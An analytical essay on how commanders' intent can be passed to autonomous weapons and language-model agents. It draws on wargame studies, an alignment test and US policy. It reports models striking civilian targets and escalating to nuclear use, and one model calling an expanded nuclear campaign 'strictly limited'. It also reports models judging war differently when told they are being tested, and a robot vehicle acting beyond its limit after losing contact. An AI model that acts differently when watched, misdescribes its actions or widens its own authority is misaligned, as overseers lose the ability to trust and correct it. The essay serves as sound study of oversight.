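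Hepworth and colleagues base their more generous ratings on a fictional story about a robot vehicle that evacuates a casualty. The vehicle interprets its orders well because the writers decided that it would, so the story illustrates what a machine would have to do but is not evidence that one can. They acknowledge that in a real mission someone would have to encode the intent in a form the machine can act on. They also note that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined what it would mean for the machine, which makes a "yes" rating hard to test. Bunker's "yes and no" still seems the better rating for intent, orders and initiative.

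One-way confidence can be enough to make a commander use a machine, but it can also be misplaced. Michael (2020) argued in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these principles suit autonomous weapons and that trust is the central one. He cited a survey in which troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones. Patriot crews also grew more confident with familiarity, and some of that confidence turned out to be unjustified. Hepworth and colleagues give a milder example, in which a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. The soldiers may come to treat it like the platoon's dog.

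### A wrong decision in Khowst

Human judgement in the field also fails, sometimes even when several sources of information agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former U.S. Army Ranger describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised his men to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

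The reports may have been less independent than they seemed. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see movement as hostile, so the snipers and the gunners could have made the same mistake for the same reason. The Patriot batteries that agreed about a missile in 2003 had a similar problem. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

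Ramos nevertheless argues that a human should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His own case is awkward support for this, because he had air support, radios, elite troops and decades of doctrine, and still got it wrong. It is better evidence of what people can do after a mistake. When a panicked call came over the radio, he understood it without needing a rule and immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. To respond to such a call, a munition would need a working receiver, software that could interpret a frightened voice, and permission to abandon its attack.

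### From an order to an action

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how a system built around a language model would handle an order. The model is part of an agent, a program that can use tools such as databases, sensors and other software. The agent interprets the order, breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses a tool for each task and reads the result. If it has not reached the goal, it plans again.

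For the radar, the order might read, "Stop the enemy watching the corridor until 15:00, so that our aircraft can cross unseen." The agent first has to interpret it. "Watching" could refer to the known radar or to any sensor, and the stated purpose favours the wider reading. It then drafts candidate plans, such as striking the radar, jamming it or warning the aircraft. The commander, the language model itself or a separate planner that scores each option could then choose among them. Finally, the agent turns the chosen plan into commands, for example by sending coordinates to the munition.

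An error at any stage can defeat the commander's intent, even if the other stages work perfectly. If each of the four stages independently had a 95% chance of preserving the intent, the whole sequence would preserve it only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. In practice the stages are not independent, because a wrong interpretation will usually produce plans that all share the same mistake. A commander choosing the best of three such plans may not notice that none of them serves the purpose.

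The main advantage over earlier software is that nobody has to program the goal in advance. Davidovic imagines a commander saying during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. An agent could search all the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes, even though no engineer had prepared it for hostages. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for systems that let people command autonomous vehicles in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

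The agent can also learn through language about changes that the munition's sensors could not detect. Headquarters can announce a ceasefire in one sentence. A patrol can report that it has captured a hill with a radar on it, and a language model might connect that report with the target even if no identification code has changed. In the case of the passive sensor, the agent could work out from the purpose that silencing the radar is no longer enough. It might also hold off beside the hospital without a specific rule about hospitals. All of this depends on the news reaching the agent. The enemy could jam the message or send a false one about a ceasefire, which may be harder for a system that accepts plain language to reject than for one that accepts only coded commands.

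Where the language model runs also matters. The largest models need far more computing power than a small munition can carry, so one might run at headquarters and convert the order into a pulse pattern, a search area and a time limit before launch. The model would extrapolate from the commander's purpose to produce a fixed rule, which the munition would then follow. If the munition lost contact, it would make the same mistakes after a ceasefire or a capture as one whose settings human staff had chosen.

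Davidovic objects that such agents take over the interpretation and initiative that human judgement is supposed to provide. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour, a camera measures one at 38, and the agent treats both readings as the same vehicle. If that is wrong, the commander sees one target where there are two and has no reason to question the picture. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use language-model agents to combine data and manage battles where lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future. Her argument is strongest when the commander sees only the agent's summary, and weakens when staff have the time and access to inspect the original readings.

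### Drafting courses of action

As a formal step in army planning, staff draft and compare several "courses of action", which are outline plans for the same mission, and the commander picks one. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early system in which a language model drafts these plans. The system produced initial plans within seconds and revised them in response to the commander's feedback. The paper tested it against a human expert and reinforcement-learning programs in a militarised version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and reports that it produced sound plans faster and adapted them better to the commander's intentions.

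The feedback matters because a commander who reads "attack across the northern bridge" in a draft can reply that the bridge has to survive, a limit the original order left unstated. But this works only while the commander and the system are in contact, and it reveals only the limits that a draft happens to violate.

The Pentagon has since moved towards operational use. In March 2025 it chose Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build Thunderforge, a system meant to draft operational plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first, with human oversight built in. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) also lists the rapid drafting of such plans as an emerging military use of language models.

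### Language models in simulated wars

When an order does not cover some point, a language model fills the gap with whatever its training has made likely. Wargame experiments offer some evidence of these default choices. They test obedience to a commander less, because the models usually play national leaders instead of subordinates.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best models. In each simulation, six copies of one model ran six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, a copy could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on airbases, power stations and hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

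At least one copy struck a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of the Llama simulations, a third of the GPT-4o simulations and a sixth of the Gemini simulations. The average number of such strikes per simulation was 3.47 for Llama, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini, though only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Each simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so Llama's average is about 1.4% of the maximum. As with the Patriots, a small error rate per decision can make at least one error in a campaign very likely.

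The menu named each target, so the models did not mistake a hospital for a barracks. That makes the result more worrying as evidence about values, but listing a refugee camp as a possible target may also prompt choices that a model would not have proposed by itself. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of only a few turns would not have shown.

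In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing an action with a more extreme one.

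| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% represents two cases. Simulated accidents caused both, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini's single case was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which began with a minimal concession. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

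GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The result still matters for plain-language orders because most such orders contain a time limit. A commander who writes "until 15:00" intends to limit the operation, but a model could treat the approaching deadline as a reason to take greater risks.

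Subordinates often repeat an order in their own words so that the commander can check they have understood it. Payne's games suggest that this check is weaker with a language model. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign while describing its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". A commander who read only the description might have thought that the model shared his sense of restraint.

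Nobody could die in these games, and none of the models had a human superior who could veto a move. Payne also reports that older models tended to escalate in earlier studies, and that in one of these, a simulated crisis between the United States and China, they were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Such comparisons with people are valuable because human players also take risks in games that they would not take in a war.

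### What one sentence changes

A commander might try to correct these defaults by adding a sentence about values to the order. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested one such sentence on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high forecasts for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

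The sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It also changed which facts mattered most. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models and civilian victims in three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models and the probability of success in eight.

Chupilkin's figures also give a rough measure of how much success and civilian harm each counted in the models' scores, like the weights in a reward function. To compare the two conditions, he rescaled the scores so that each model's answers had the same spread. Without the sentence, a high probability of success raised the score by 1.14 units and high civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81, cancelling about 71% of the benefit. With the sentence, the effects were 0.79 and 0.88, so the casualties outweighed the benefit by about 11%. This change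 came mostly from success counting for less, as the increase in the weight on civilian casualties was too small to distinguish from no change.

Most commanders who mention civilians in an order still want the aircraft to get through the corridor, and want the system to search harder for a way to do that without hurting anyone. A system that instead places less weight on success may abandon the mission too early. However, the experiment used an unusual sentence about testing, and an order containing the words "avoid civilian casualties" might have a different effect.

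The sentence also complicates testing. If a model gives civilians more relative weight when told that someone is testing its values, a good test result may not predict what it will do on an ordinary mission. Chupilkin did not establish that any model was being deceptive, and his scenarios were very simple. But to learn how a system would interpret real orders, an army would have to test it with orders that looked real.

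### Copying one medic's choices

General values may not be enough if a commander wants a machine to decide as a particular person would. DARPA's In the Moment programme has worked on this problem in battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. Triage is a useful test because there is often no single right answer, so competent medics may disagree.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios that other researchers have since used. It drew on earlier literature and interviews with triage experts to identify six attributes that influence triage decisions: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert (the idea that some people deserve help more than others because of how they behaved). Each scenario describes a situation and offers several choices, labelled to show whether they reflect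 a high or low level of an attribute. Most scenarios test only one attribute.

The scenarios can be used to profile a medic, by recording the choices the medic makes, and to test a machine. In a test, researchers give the system a target such as "high risk aversion" and count its answer as correct if it picks the choice with that label. The basic score is

*agreement = matching choices / scenarios*.

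*DecisionFlow* (2025) uses a high and a low version of each attribute, which makes 12 targets. Each target comes with a written description of how a decision-maker with that version of the attribute would approach military triage.

*ALIGN* (2025) shows that such a description can change a language model's decision without retraining. In one example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft both need treatment, and the thief has the more serious injuries. Without the description, the model chose to treat the thief first because of those injuries. With a prompt for high moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

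But a system can match a person's label perfectly and still often disagree with the person. Suppose a medic picks the cautious choice in seven scenarios out of ten. A system with the target "high risk aversion" that picks the cautious choice every time gets a perfect score against the label, but agrees with the medic in only seven cases. A system that copies the medic's average, by picking the cautious choice at random 70% of the time, has an expected agreement of only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. To do better than 70%, a system has to predict which scenarios led the medic to take a risk, and for that it needs something like the medic's reasons. Ten scenarios also give only a rough estimate of how often the medic is cautious, since seven cautious choices are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

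A faithful copy of a person's judgement can also be undesirable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who first treated those who seemed to deserve it most could therefore break the law, and so could a machine that copied the medic perfectly. Developers would have to decide which of a person's habits to copy and which to override.

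In the Moment also supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applied the idea to people choosing insurance. The same method could in principle profile a commander's attitude to risk, delay or civilian harm. However, triage scenarios offer a short list of choices, while a commander facing a passive sensor or a ceasefire may first have to recognise that there is a decision to make. A profile based on multiple-choice answers doesn't measure that ability.

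### Whether taught values carry over

Developers can try to teach a model values that it will apply to new cases, either by training it on many examples of correct behaviour or by teaching it the reasons for that behaviour. Armies do both with soldiers. They drill them in responses to familiar situations, and they teach them doctrine and past battles, which are meant to help in unfamiliar ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares similar approaches on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test that placed it in very different, fictional dilemmas. Stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped when used as training material, as did documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. A model trained on cases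 that closely resembled the test scored better on it but did no better in separate audits.

For a military system, this suggests that a thousand examples of radars beside hospitals may teach less than an explanation of why hospitals matter. A model trained on the examples might spare hospitals but attack a school serving as a clinic. But an experiment on ethical advice can't show how well the explanation would work in combat, where an enemy may disguise a command post as a clinic.

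More recent evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of language models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to make a model act on its developers' intentions and values. According to Lindsey, attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, since one method can generalize better than another even if most attempts generalize poorly.

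Failures in civilian tests of this kind are stronger evidence about combat than successes are. If values fail to carry over between two sorts of office work, there is little reason to expect them to carry over from an office to a battlefield. Success is weaker evidence because a civilian model can often stay safe by refusing to do anything harmful, while the software in a weapon has to attack some targets and spare others that look nearly identical. Training that made the software more reluctant in general would make it less likely to attack hospitals but useless against radars.

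A more direct test would be to rerun Shattuck and Woods's experiment with a language model in place of the company commanders and ask the officer who wrote the order whether each response was what he wanted. He would have to judge the responses without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The model would have to beat the company commanders' 34%. With 100 different changes of situation, a system that truly matched the intent 80% of the time would usually score between 72% and 88%, a range narrow enough to distinguish it from the human result.

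## Limits on initiative: when the machine must stop or ask

A language model that matched its commander's intent 80% of the time would still get one case in five wrong, which is a high error rate when the cases involve weapons. Commanders can reduce the damage by combining the two ways of transferring intent. They let the machine extrapolate from a goal or purpose, but only within bounds, called delegation limits, that people fixed before launch. Beyond those limits, the machine must stop or ask a human before it acts.

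For the munition over the air corridor, the order might read, "Keep the enemy from watching the corridor until 15:00, stay inside this area, and ask before you strike anything except the radar." The munition can then jam the radar, wait or warn the aircraft without asking. If it discovers the passive sensor, its planner may calculate that striking it would serve the purpose, but the munition has to ask first. A delegation limit removes options from the planner's list, as the cap on expected harm in the reward formula does, but it also specifies what the munition does when none of the remaining options would achieve the purpose.

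### Kinds of limit

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes a summary of the Geneva talks that lists constraints on a weapon's tasks, target profiles, time frame and area of movement. A machine that makes its own plans also needs limits on how much risk it may take, how far it may depart from the plan and how much uncertainty it may act under.

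| Limit | What the machine compares | A sensible response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its position with a line on a map | Turn back, or abort the attack |
| Time | Its clock with a deadline | Abort |
| Risk | Its estimate of harm or exposure with a cap | Hold, look for a safer plan, then ask |
| Deviation from plan | The expected delay or detour with an allowance | Continue if small, ask if large |
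| Confidence | Its estimated chance of error with a threshold | Hold and ask |

Area and time limits are the easiest to enforce, because a simple program separate from the planner can check them. An enemy can still make the machine misjudge its position by faking satellite navigation signals. The other limits depend on estimates, which often come from the same software that made the plan. If that software has no record of a new hospital, it will calculate a low risk to civilians and the munition will strike without asking.

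The available responses also depend on the machine. A loitering munition can hold by circling until its fuel runs low, and a ground vehicle can park, but a fast missile close to its target can only continue or abort.

### When to ask

Asking costs something, because the target may escape or an aircraft may fly into danger while the machine waits. If q is the chance that it has misread the commander's intent, L the loss from acting on the mistake and W the cost of waiting for an answer, the simplest rule is:

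*Ask if* q × L > W.

Suppose acting on a misreading would lose 100 points and waiting for an answer would lose 3. If the chance of a misreading is 5%, the expected loss from going ahead is 5 points, so the machine should ask. It should go ahead only if that chance is below 3%. A machine choosing between two roads might lose only 10 points by choosing wrongly. With the same 5% chance of error, its expected loss is 0.5 points, less than the loss from waiting, so it should carry on.

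The rule assumes that a correct answer always arrives. If it arrives in time with probability a, and the machine otherwise goes ahead as planned, asking costs W + (1 − a)qL on average and not asking costs qL. Asking is then worthwhile only if

a × q × L > W.

In the example, a has to exceed 60%, which a busy operator may not manage even over a perfect link. According to Puscas, people assigned to supervise a machine can't keep up their attention for long, and they become less alert as the machine becomes more reliable. One expert told her that command centres often go from nothing happening to a sudden event, and that operators then struggle to make sense of the situation "no matter how good the interface is". Designers can prompt operators occasionally or ask them to search for particular objects, but another expert she interviewed thought the real remedy was to give them meaningful work.

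Operators also depend on what the machine shows them. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to a badly designed display, which made the aircraft seem to be descending towards them, and partly to too much trust in the Aegis system. If a munition asks permission to strike "a radar" and sends only a close-up picture, an operator may quickly approve a strike they would have refused had they seen the hospital beside it.

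### Whether the machine can tell when it is unsure

The machine can follow the rule only if it has a good estimate of q. If it estimates the chance of a misreading at 2% when the true figure is 5%, it calculates an expected loss of 2 from acting, which is less than the loss of 3 from waiting, and goes ahead.

An estimate can also be right on average and still be useless. Take 100 decisions, five of which rest on a misreading, with the same costs as before and correct answers to every question:

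| Policy | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 500 |
| Always ask | 100 | 300 |
| Ask in 20 doubtful cases, which include four of the five misreadings | 20 | 160 |
| Ask only about the five misreadings | 5 | 15 |

A machine that reports a 5% doubt in every case is right on average, but it asks every time, for a total penalty of 300. To do better, it has to distinguish the doubtful cases from the others. Asking constantly may also lead to worse answers. In its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

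An estimate based on an image recogniser's score can be far off. In the district with five armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, a munition that treated a score of 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right would put the chance of a mistake at 2% and not ask, although the true chance would be about 80%.

Doubt about an order is harder to measure than doubt about an object. Engineers can have a language model interpret the same order 20 times and treat disagreement among the answers as doubt. If the model takes "watching" to mean the known radar 19 times and any sensor once, the estimated doubt is 5%. This method finds ambiguous wording, but it misses any mistake the model makes every time. Payne's nuclear crisis games showed that asking a model to describe what it is about to do isn't a reliable check either.

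A rerun of Shattuck and Woods's experiment could test this directly if the model also gave its confidence in each response. The officer who wrote the order would have to grade about 100 responses that the model gave without asking, and find no errors, to show that the model was wrong less than 3% of the time in such cases.

### The casualty evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate delegation limits with their story about the robot vehicle. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The vehicle offers the commander three routes: a fast one across open ground, one partly covered by trees, and a slow, steep one that is well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above the normal level. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected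 travel time, it must "notify [the commander] with a recommendation".

The trail is dry, and the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander, who agrees. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this too, but the message fails because it is in a communications dead zone. It sends a second message to say it is going ahead, and takes the detour. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the news and replies, "Detour approved", and the soldier reaches the hospital.

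The researchers consider this disciplined initiative, the army term for independent action within the commander's intent, and compare it to what a human team would expect. Given the facts of the story, they are right. If the journey takes an hour, the limit is three minutes and the detour takes just over four, so the vehicle exceeded its limit by about a minute. If it had waited in a dead zone, the soldier could have died.

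The limit is ambiguous because the commander asked for notice and a recommendation but did not explicitly tell the vehicle to wait for approval. Taken literally, the order required only a message, though the researchers treat the detour as beyond the vehicle's authority without the commander's consent. The order also leaves open whether delays add up. The slowdown and the detour may together have caused a delay of 9–10%, and a vehicle that treats each delay separately could make five detours of 4% each without reporting any.

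The commander's later approval is weak evidence that the vehicle decided well. By the time the commander replied, the detour was under way and nothing had gone wrong. If the vehicle had driven into an ambush, the commander might have condemned the same decision, even though it was based on the same information.

### Replacing the evacuation with an attack

A commander sends a munition to destroy a radar and orders it to report if the chance of harming civilians rises above 5%. A lorry parks nearby and raises the chance to 3%, so the munition adjusts its angle of approach and continues. Then the radar moves to the edge of a village, and the chance rises to 7%. The munition reports this, but the message fails, so it sends another and strikes. The commander's approval arrives ten minutes later.

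Few officers would call the strike proper initiative, although the percentages and the order of events are the same as for the vehicle's detour. The vehicle could still turn back when the commander's reply arrived, but a strike cannot be undone. Waiting was dangerous for the wounded soldier, whereas the munition could have kept circling. The soldier also stood to gain from the detour, while the villagers gain nothing from the strike.

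Waiting isn't always safe in an attack either. If the radar is guiding missiles towards friendly aircraft, holding fire may kill their crews, and a human officer might reasonably strike without permission. But a commander who wants a munition to do the same can authorise it in advance, for example by allowing a 10% risk to civilians if aircraft are under fire and nobody answers its request for permission. The commander has then made the choice, and the machine doesn't have to infer permission from a broken link.

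The researchers call the detour a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy", which means the vehicle gained freedom when it lost contact. That is sensible for movements that the machine can reverse and that endanger few outsiders, but it is a poor principle for the use of force, because enemy jamming or a hill that blocks the signal could then widen a weapon's authority to kill.

### The American requirement to terminate or ask

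The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its intended time, area and other constraints to terminate the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

The 2012 edition, which the United States quoted in Geneva, mentioned only time, and required a weapon to terminate or "seek" further input. The difference between seeking and obtaining input matters when the link is down, because a weapon that sends a request and gets no reply has sought input without obtaining it. Under the 2023 wording, the munition at the edge of the village would have to break off if its commander had made the 5% figure a constraint on the engagement. The directive doesn't apply to the evacuation vehicle, which is unarmed.

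Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the added area limit bars the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch (2023) also welcomed the addition, though it considers the directive inadequate overall. Scharre notes that the testing requirement has been softened. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave as required, where it previously had to "ensure" it. The wording may change more often because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for a review every year.

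The department doesn't want weapons that break off an engagement whenever there is uncertainty. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that eliminated the risk "by never engaging targets" would not meet that aim.

### The ceasefire

In the second change to the radar example, the two sides agree to a ceasefire while the munition is in the air. The terminate-or-ask requirement, which the United States offered as a safeguard for this situation, takes effect only when the weapon can't finish within its constraints. If the ceasefire begins at 14:10 and the munition reaches the radar at 14:20, the munition is inside its area and 40 minutes ahead of its deadline. It can complete the engagement as planned, so the requirement doesn't make it stop or ask.

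A confidence limit based on the munition's sensors doesn't help, because the radar looks and transmits as before. The munition's only clue is the time since its last contact with headquarters. If commanders cancel such orders at a rate of r per hour, the chance that this order has lapsed after t hours of silence is

q = 1 − e^(−rt).

With a waiting cost of 3, the rule for asking then gives a maximum period of silence:

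| Cancellations per hour | Ask after, if a wrong strike costs 100 | Ask after, if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no talks) | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 0.1 (talks close to agreement) | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

The right-hand column probably suits a ceasefire better, because a single strike could restart the war. On a one-hour mission with no talks under way, the munition never needs to ask whether a ceasefire has begun. If talks are close to agreement, it should check just before it strikes. These rates are invented for illustration. Real ones would have to come from people who follow the negotiations, because the munition can't observe them.

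Staff can apply the same idea without the formula by making the authorisation expire. The munition might need a coded renewal from headquarters every 15 minutes and lose its permission to attack without one. If the ceasefire came just after a renewal, the munition could still attack, but for at most 15 minutes instead of an hour. If the two sides announce a starting time in advance, staff can also set the authorisation to expire before then.

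### When the link is lost

A machine can ask for instructions only over a working two-way link. The enemy can jam that link, and a munition that transmits a question may also give away its position. When no answer can get through, asking is not worth even a brief delay, however great the doubt. The machine then follows a default, which somebody has to choose before launch.

| Default without contact | If a ceasefire has begun | If the fighting continues |
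|---|---|---|
| Abort | No attack | The enemy saves the radar with a jammer |
| Hold until contact returns or time runs out | No attack, unless contact returns without the news | The radar survives unless contact returns, but its crew may switch it off in fear |
| Continue under the last order | Attacks the radar | Attacks the radar |
| Continue with more freedom | Attacks the radar, or perhaps another sensor | Can adapt to changes, with more room for mistakes |

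Militaries have a good reason to dislike the first two defaults. Hepworth and colleagues argue that continuous human oversight gives an enemy more to attack through electronic warfare, and that delegating decisions makes a force more resilient. Under either default, an enemy could use a jammer as a very cheap air defence, stopping every munition within range. Continuing under the last order prevents this, but the machine could then keep attacking after a ceasefire, as it would under a fixed rule.

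Whether a munition that has lost contact should continue or abort by default depends on the mission. The commander can compare the loss from aborting with the expected loss from continuing, q × L, where q is the chance of a ceasefire and L is the loss from a strike after one. Suppose the loss is 20 points for aborting and 1,000 for a strike after a ceasefire. If no talks are under way, the chance of a ceasefire during the hour might be 0.1%, so the expected loss from continuing is 1 point and the munition should continue. If talks are close to agreement and the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 100 points and it should abort. Holding first is often better than either, as long as there is time left to act and some hope of regaining contact.

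If enemy jamming has cut off the signal, the enemy may well still be fighting, which makes a ceasefire less likely. But front-line units don't always hear of a ceasefire at once, and a munition may be unable to tell jamming from a hill blocking the signal or a broken radio.

The 2012 edition of the American directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. This would not protect a radar that an operator had chosen before the ceasefire. The 2023 edition omits the rule. Instead, as Scharre explains, a weapon with any autonomous mode must be reviewed, with certain exceptions.

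Under one of those exceptions, the department allows some autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles without senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and can intervene. Scharre points out that the old edition required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new edition also permits supervision over a network. This makes the default more important, because if an enemy jams the network and nobody is nearby, the weapon will stop firing only if its designers set it to do so.

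## Predicting what each kind of system will do

To choose a sensible default for a lost link, a commander has to predict whether the munition will strike, jam, wait or turn back, and what will happen as a result. The result includes whether the friendly aircraft cross the corridor unseen and whether people on the ground are killed. A commander can often predict either the action or the result much better than the other.

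### Actions and results

| How people transfer the intent | The machine's action | The result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Easy to predict for any given reading | As intended only if the world matches the planners' picture of it |
| Goal, purpose or examples | Hard to foresee in detail | As intended more often, if the goal is right and the machine's picture of the world is good |

In the radar example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the enemy relies on the radar for the whole hour and a 30% chance that a passive sensor takes over. A munition with fixed settings strikes the radar if it is transmitting, and the strike works 90% of the time. If the radar goes silent, the munition circles, and the aircraft have a 20% chance of crossing unseen. The chance of the intended result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. A goal-driven munition jams the radar, strikes if jamming fails, and sends a warning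 if it detects the passive sensor. Using the odds from the earlier calculations, it succeeds 96% of the time against the radar and 70% against the sensor, for an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 88%.

If the munition has a goal, the commander gets the intended result more often but may not know beforehand whether it will jam, strike or do something nobody thought of. The advantage also depends on which goal the designers choose. If they had rewarded the munition for silencing the radar, it would send no warning, and the 88% would fall to 73%.

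Two real cases fit the table. In 2003, anyone who knew the Patriot's criteria and the Tornado's flight path could have worked out that the computer would classify the jet as a missile, though nobody wanted that result. Heron's dogfighting agent surprised observers with its head-on attacks, but its victory over the pilot was much less surprising given its record against other programs. That record could help predict only how the agent would do on what the contest scored, which did not include the risk of a collision.

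*Unpredictability of AI* (2019), much like the former British doctrine, says that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. But a strike on the wrong people is an outcome in itself, even if the aircraft then get through. A commander can reasonably accept that a machine's movements will be unpredictable and still insist on knowing what it will attack.

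### UNIDIR's account of predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with understandability. It argues that an AI system should do what people expect and that "it must do so for intelligible reasons". Holland Michel also asks how much of each property a weapon needs in a given use, which implies that no single threshold suits every weapon.

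*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a summary, describes a study that considers the role of predictability and understandability before, during and after a system's use. Before launch, a commander mainly needs to predict what the system will do. During the mission, an operator has to understand the system well enough to notice that something is going wrong, and afterwards investigators need to find out why it went wrong.

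A system can be predictable without being understandable, or understandable without being predictable. Engineers may know from long testing how often a neural network recognises tanks in a certain kind of picture without knowing what it responds to. If it responds to mud, its results will be predictable as long as the tanks are muddy, and only someone who understands the network will expect it to miss clean tanks on tarmac. A planner may be understandable but hard to predict. Engineers can read every line of its calculation after the flight, but nobody could have predicted the plan without knowing what its sensors would detect.

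Predictability also differs from reliability, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, because a failure can be predictable. A commander who knows that a munition always misses in fog can avoid using it in fog. A munition that misses one time in twenty for no apparent reason may be harder to use safely, even though it misses less often.

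Miklai's *Black Box paradox* cites three sources of unpredictability from Holland Michel's study: inadequate training, unverified data and changing environments. A system can therefore behave predictably in simulation and still surprise people in the field. UNIDIR (2025) also traced unpredictable outcomes to the quality, availability and biases of data.

More recently, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers should judge the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes, because each step shapes the next. Suppose a planning agent takes 20 steps, and each has a 95% chance of coming out the same way when staff run it again. Two runs would match at every step only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Two staffs could therefore give the agent the same problem and get different plans without either having made a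 mistake. A commander can still judge each plan, but to predict what the agent will propose, someone has to measure how widely its plans vary.

### How fixed rules surprise people

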